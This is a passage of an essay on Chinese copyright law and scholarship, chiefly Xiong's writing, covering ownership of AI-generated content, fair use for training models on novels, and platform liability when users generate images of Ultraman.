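A later change in American law showed another advantage of relying on the Chinese statute. In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation in a dispute with the photographer Lynn Goldsmith. Jin Haijun (2024), in *合理使用认定中"转换性使用"的重新界定*, explains that new expression or meaning is no longer enough by itself to make a use transformative. If the new work has much the same purpose as the original, the user needs a separate justification for copying. A Chinese court that had borrowed the older American test would have to decide whether to follow this change, while one using Xiong's approach would still begin with the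 words of the Chinese exception.

Xiong gives courts more room to recognise new rights for owners than new exceptions for users. The law's text supports this difference, because the list of rights ends with an open clause and the list of exceptions does not. But Xiong had opposed statutory licences partly because legislators learn too late how markets have changed. The same delay can leave a useful new practice without an exception, and under Xiong's reading a court could allow the practice only if it fitted an exception already on the list.

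## Writing on AI-generated content and AI training, 2017 to 2026

In 2017, while the dispute over exclusive music licences was still going on, the journal *Intellectual Property* (知识产权) published Xiong's *人工智能生成内容的著作权认定*, on how to determine copyright in AI-generated content. Ding's *通用人工智能视野下著作权法的逻辑回归* (2023) cites it as part of the debate over whether AI output can be a work and who would own it. Ding does not report Xiong's answers or what prompted the article.

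Chinese scholars were divided at the time. Wang, who later opposed Xiong on exclusive licences, argued in 2017 that AI software only applies algorithms, rules and templates, which leaves no room for an author's personality. Wang also argued that copyright is meant to encourage people to create, and a machine cannot respond to a reward. Yu (2022) takes up this argument in *再论人工智能生成内容在著作权法上的权益归属*.

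Scholars who accepted AI output as works still had to decide who owned them, and many turned to the rules on legal-person works. If the law can treat a company as the author of its anthem, it could also treat the owner or user of an AI system as the author of the system's output. Li (2023), in *中国におけるAI生成物の著作物性及び権利帰属に関する一考察*, describes this as the majority view among these scholars but does not name Xiong as a supporter.

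Xiong (2025), in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, presents AI-generated content as the next stage of the user-created content that Xiong had studied in 2014. Internet platforms had let ordinary people build on other people's works, and AI made this easier still. Xiong does not give a personal reason for taking up the subject.

### When a machine's output counts as a work

By 2024, according to Xiong and Zhang, countries widely agreed that AI output could be a work only if a human took part in creating it, but still disagreed about whether it should belong to the system's user or its designer. If a novelist drafts a chapter with a chatbot, the novelist would own it under the first rule and the AI company would own it under the second. A rule favouring designers could give one company the copyright in millions of customers' texts.

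The best-known early Chinese ruling on AI-generated content gave the copyright to neither an individual user nor the software's developer. On 20 August 2018, Tencent's Dreamwriter software wrote a report on the Shanghai stock market in about two minutes. Another company copied the report to its website the same day, including the note that a robot had written it, and Tencent sued in Shenzhen.

As Li recounts, the court first examined the text, which contained a clearly ordered selection and analysis of that morning's market data, and then how Tencent had produced it. Nobody intervened during the two minutes of writing, but Tencent's staff had already chosen the types of data, the conditions that would trigger an article, the templates and the sample texts. The court counted these choices as part of the creative process. It treated the report as a legal-person work and gave the copyright to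 the Tencent company that directed the staff. That company used Dreamwriter under a licence from the affiliate that had developed it.

The result resembles the proposal to borrow the rules on legal-person works, but the court based it on choices by Tencent's staff and did not need to treat the software as an author. Xiong's 2025 article cites the judgment as an example of AI output that counts as a work. Li's account does not link the judgment to Xiong's 2017 article.

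In a Beijing case from the same period, a law firm used a legal database to generate a statistical report automatically, and its staff then sorted and analysed the results to write an article. According to Ding, the court refused copyright in the automatic report but protected the finished article.

The Beijing Internet Court went further in 2023, in a case about a picture made with an image generator. The user had entered prompts, looked at the first result, and then changed the picture several times by adding prompts, listing things to leave out and adjusting the settings. The court protected the picture because it found that this process showed the user's original contribution. Cao Bo (2026), in *AIGC著作权保护与知识生产的体系冲突及协调路径*, treats the case as a landmark and notes that a later ruling followed the same reasoning.

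The user in the Beijing case did more immediate work than Tencent's staff, but had less control over the details. Dreamwriter filled in templates that people had designed. An image generator determines where each line and shadow goes, and its user can only accept the result or try again.

Ding compares AI users and designers to thesis supervisors. A supervisor may choose the topic, suggest the structure and supply the main arguments, but the student is the author because the student writes the words. Likewise, someone who enters a prompt may contribute only ideas, which copyright does not protect, while the machine produces the expression. Ding would protect what a person adds to the machine's output and leave the rest free for anyone to use.

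Supporters of user ownership can point to an American ruling, cited by Li, that gave the copyright in a portrait to the photographer rather than the camera's manufacturer, because the photographer had chosen and arranged the scene. But a photographer can see the scene before taking the picture, while a user often cannot predict what an image generator will produce. Wan and Li (2026) argue in *论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现* that even elaborate instructions do not necessarily create a stable link between the user's choices and the result.

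The number of prompts is a poor measure of authorship. A hundred attempts at "a sad woman by a river" may show patience but little control over the picture, while three precise corrections to the pose, the light and the position of the boat may shape much more of it. A court can tell the difference only if the user keeps a record. In June 2026, *人工智能月刊*, published by the law firm Merits & Tree, reported that the Guangzhou Internet Court had refused to treat an AI illustration as a work because there was too little evidence of how its maker had created it.

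Xiong and Zhang's requirement of human participation is consistent with all of these rulings. That also makes it little help in deciding hard cases, since almost every AI picture begins with something a person typed.

### Training a model on 50,000 novels

On training, Xiong and Zhang contrast countries that lead in AI with those trying to catch up. The leaders mostly rely on court decisions and wait for the copyright and AI industries to bargain, hoping the two will find new ways to cooperate. Those catching up more often pass laws that give AI developers room to grow. Given China's level of technology and the position of its industry, Xiong and Zhang recommend adapting the second group's experience to China's own three-step test. They argue that China should drop the "non-profit" and "moderate" requirements when applying fair use to machine learning.

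Several existing exceptions have limits of this kind. Amateur performances must be free, quotations must be of a reasonable length, and researchers may make only a small number of copies. A company that copies whole novels to build a product for sale would meet none of these conditions.

Suppose the company wants 50,000 novels. Copyright has expired in 10,000 of them, so the company may use those freely. An online fiction platform controls the rights to another 30,000, and each of the last 10,000 belongs to a different author.

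Dropping the two limits would stop the company's profit motive and the scale of its copying from ruling out fair use. But the company would still need an exception that covers training, and the current list has none. A court could stretch the research exception, although Xiong argued in 2019 that courts should not create new exceptions. A new exception added by lawmakers would be safer. Yu cites a proposal by the copyright scholar Wu Handong to add text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections) to the list. Guan (2025), in *生成式人工智能相关版权争议焦点问题探讨*, also supports a fair-use rule for such mining.

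The company would then have to show that training does not interfere with the novels' normal use or unreasonably harm their authors. Who owns the novels matters here. If, for illustration, each novel is worth 200 yuan to the company as training material, and finding and bargaining with one author costs 1,000 yuan, separate deals with the 10,000 authors make no sense. A contract with the platform might cost 1 million yuan to negotiate, but would cover novels worth 6 million.

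The individual authors' novels may meet Xiong's 2011 test of market failure, but the platform's do not, because the company and the platform could both gain from a licence. The "non-profit" and "moderate" limits do not distinguish between the two groups, so removing them would help the company with both. A court could still treat training licences as part of a novel's normal market and require the company to pay the platform. The company would argue that nobody would buy such licences if the law allowed training without them. How courts resolve this circular argument may matter more to authors than the two limits do.

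The 2024 recommendation also departs from Xiong's earlier preference for private bargaining. In 2014 Xiong wanted Chinese industries to negotiate their own music rules. Ten years later, Xiong and Zhang described the leading AI countries as waiting for industries to negotiate, and advised China not to wait. Xiong had opposed most statutory licences because they stopped owners from setting the price, but under fair use owners receive no payment at all.

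China was catching up, which explains the change but also makes the recommendation temporary. If Chinese developers became leaders, Xiong and Zhang's comparison would give China less reason to favour them over authors. Not every Chinese developer needs the help. Xiong accepts in his 2025 article that the largest platforms can obtain licences from publishers and collective management organisations, while small companies and start-ups cannot afford to. An exemption for all commercial training would save the large platforms money that they could have paid authors.

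The strongest objection concerns the authors' markets. The law firm Han Kun (2026) thinks unlicensed training may well infringe the right of reproduction, because developers load the works, analyse them and store them on servers. Xiong also says that developers collect and store existing works, so the dispute is mainly about whether an exception should excuse the copying.

Novelists whose books trained a model could lose sales if readers start buying cheap machine-written romances, even if the model never repeats their sentences. Xiong argued in a 2025 article that models learn styles, logic and ways of expression from many works and then generate something new. This helps to answer an accusation of copying, but not the complaint about lost sales, because a model that has learned a genre well will be a stronger competitor.

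Cao Bo therefore proposes compensating the people whose work developers use for training. The choice of system depends partly on the number of works. At 50 yuan a novel, the company would pay 2 million yuan for the 40,000 still in copyright. It might be able to afford that, but not the same fee for hundreds of millions of texts. Li makes this objection to a statutory licence for training and concludes that fair use would work better.

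Jiang and Lin (2025) seek a middle course in *生成式人工智能语料训练的知识产权监管制度*, combining flexible fair use with Creative Commons-style licences for training. The licences would reduce bargaining costs, as Xiong had hoped they would for remixes, but would not help an author who refuses the terms.

### When users generate a protected character

Xiong's 2025 article focuses on the platforms that offer AI models to the public, rather than the companies that train them. It discusses two rulings on images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. Users could generate pictures that closely resembled the character, and the courts had to decide whether the platforms were responsible.

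The Guangzhou Internet Court held a platform liable partly because it had no complaints system, did not warn users about possible infringement and did not label its output clearly. Xiong reads the ruling as treating the platform as if it had supplied the pictures itself. The Hangzhou Internet Court treated the platform in its case more like a service that other people had misused. It held that the platform did not have to check every prompt in advance and would be liable only if it was at fault for a specific infringement. An appeal court upheld that decision. Both internet courts nevertheless found that the platforms had not taken adequate measures.

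Xiong prefers the Hangzhou approach and would apply China's "safe harbour" rules, which protect an online service from liability for its users' infringements if it meets certain conditions, such as acting on complaints. Xiong gives three reasons for including AI platforms:

- the platform does not store the infringing picture before a user requests it;
- it cannot determine exactly what the model will produce, and the same prompt may give different results;
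- the user, rather than the platform, decides whether to publish the picture.

Chinese regulations are less clear. The government's 2023 interim measures on generative AI define these companies as service providers but give them the responsibilities of content producers. Xiong argues that the measures serve public security and other regulatory aims, so courts should not use them directly to decide copyright liability. Xiong also does not want an entirely new legal category. The United States and the European Union both adapted their rules for storage services when new kinds of platform appeared, although the EU placed heavier duties on some large ones.

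Under Xiong's proposal, a platform that merely answers prompts would not normally be expected to know that a user wants an infringing picture, but one that encouraged users to ask for Ultraman would be. After a valid complaint, the platform should label the disputed material, pass the complaint to the user and provide a way to challenge it. It should change the model's parameters only if there is evidence that a particular prompt repeatedly produces the infringing material.

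Xiong doubts that stricter duties would work. Video platforms can compare an upload with a digital fingerprint of the original, but an image generator draws the character differently each time. Developers also cannot reliably tell which training data caused a resemblance, and users can avoid a list of forbidden words by describing the character instead. These are good reasons not to demand perfect prevention, but weaker reasons against blocking a famous character's name, a simple measure that would stop some infringements. The Guangzhou court specifically mentioned keyword filtering.

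Xiong's comparison with search engines is also limited because a search engine leads users to copies that other people have put online, whereas an AI platform's model produces the picture. The comparison works best for a platform that runs someone else's model. Xiong acknowledges that a platform that designed its own model has influenced the style and preferences of the output through training.

Xiong's arguments about liability and ownership are also in some tension. He argues that the platform should not be directly liable, partly because neither it nor the prompt determines the result. But if the same prompt can produce different pictures, users have a weaker claim to have determined the expression. Xiong could answer that a person may be responsible for requesting and publishing a picture without being its author. The user's responsibility for an Ultraman picture would then not be evidence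 that the user owns the copyright in anything new in it.

Later legal writing partly supports Xiong on platforms. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, report that courts in three Chinese regions agree that platforms need not screen prompts or users' training data in advance. The courts also agree that a platform does not directly infringe when users upload the data, write the prompts and publish the result. This position is narrower than a general exemption, since many platforms choose the training data themselves. The Hangzhou court ruled before Xiong's article appeared, so the article cannot have influenced its decision.

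Other scholars reject the approach altogether. In February 2026, the newsletter of Zhongnan's Intellectual Property Research Center, where Xiong once worked, listed an article against applying the rules on online infringement to generative AI services. It also listed a study of statutory licensing for works used in large language models.

The Supreme People's Court announced in April 2026 that it was drafting guidance on AI disputes, as Cao Yin (2026) reported in *China's supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes*. Its 24-article opinion of 7 September covers fault, platform liability and the burden of proof, according to MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026). Xiong's 2025 article also deals mainly with fault and platform liability. The opinion left copyrightability and training open, so legislation may eventually have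 to settle the questions raised in his 2024 article. In July, Merits & Tree reported that China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, wanted to speed up work on an AI law.
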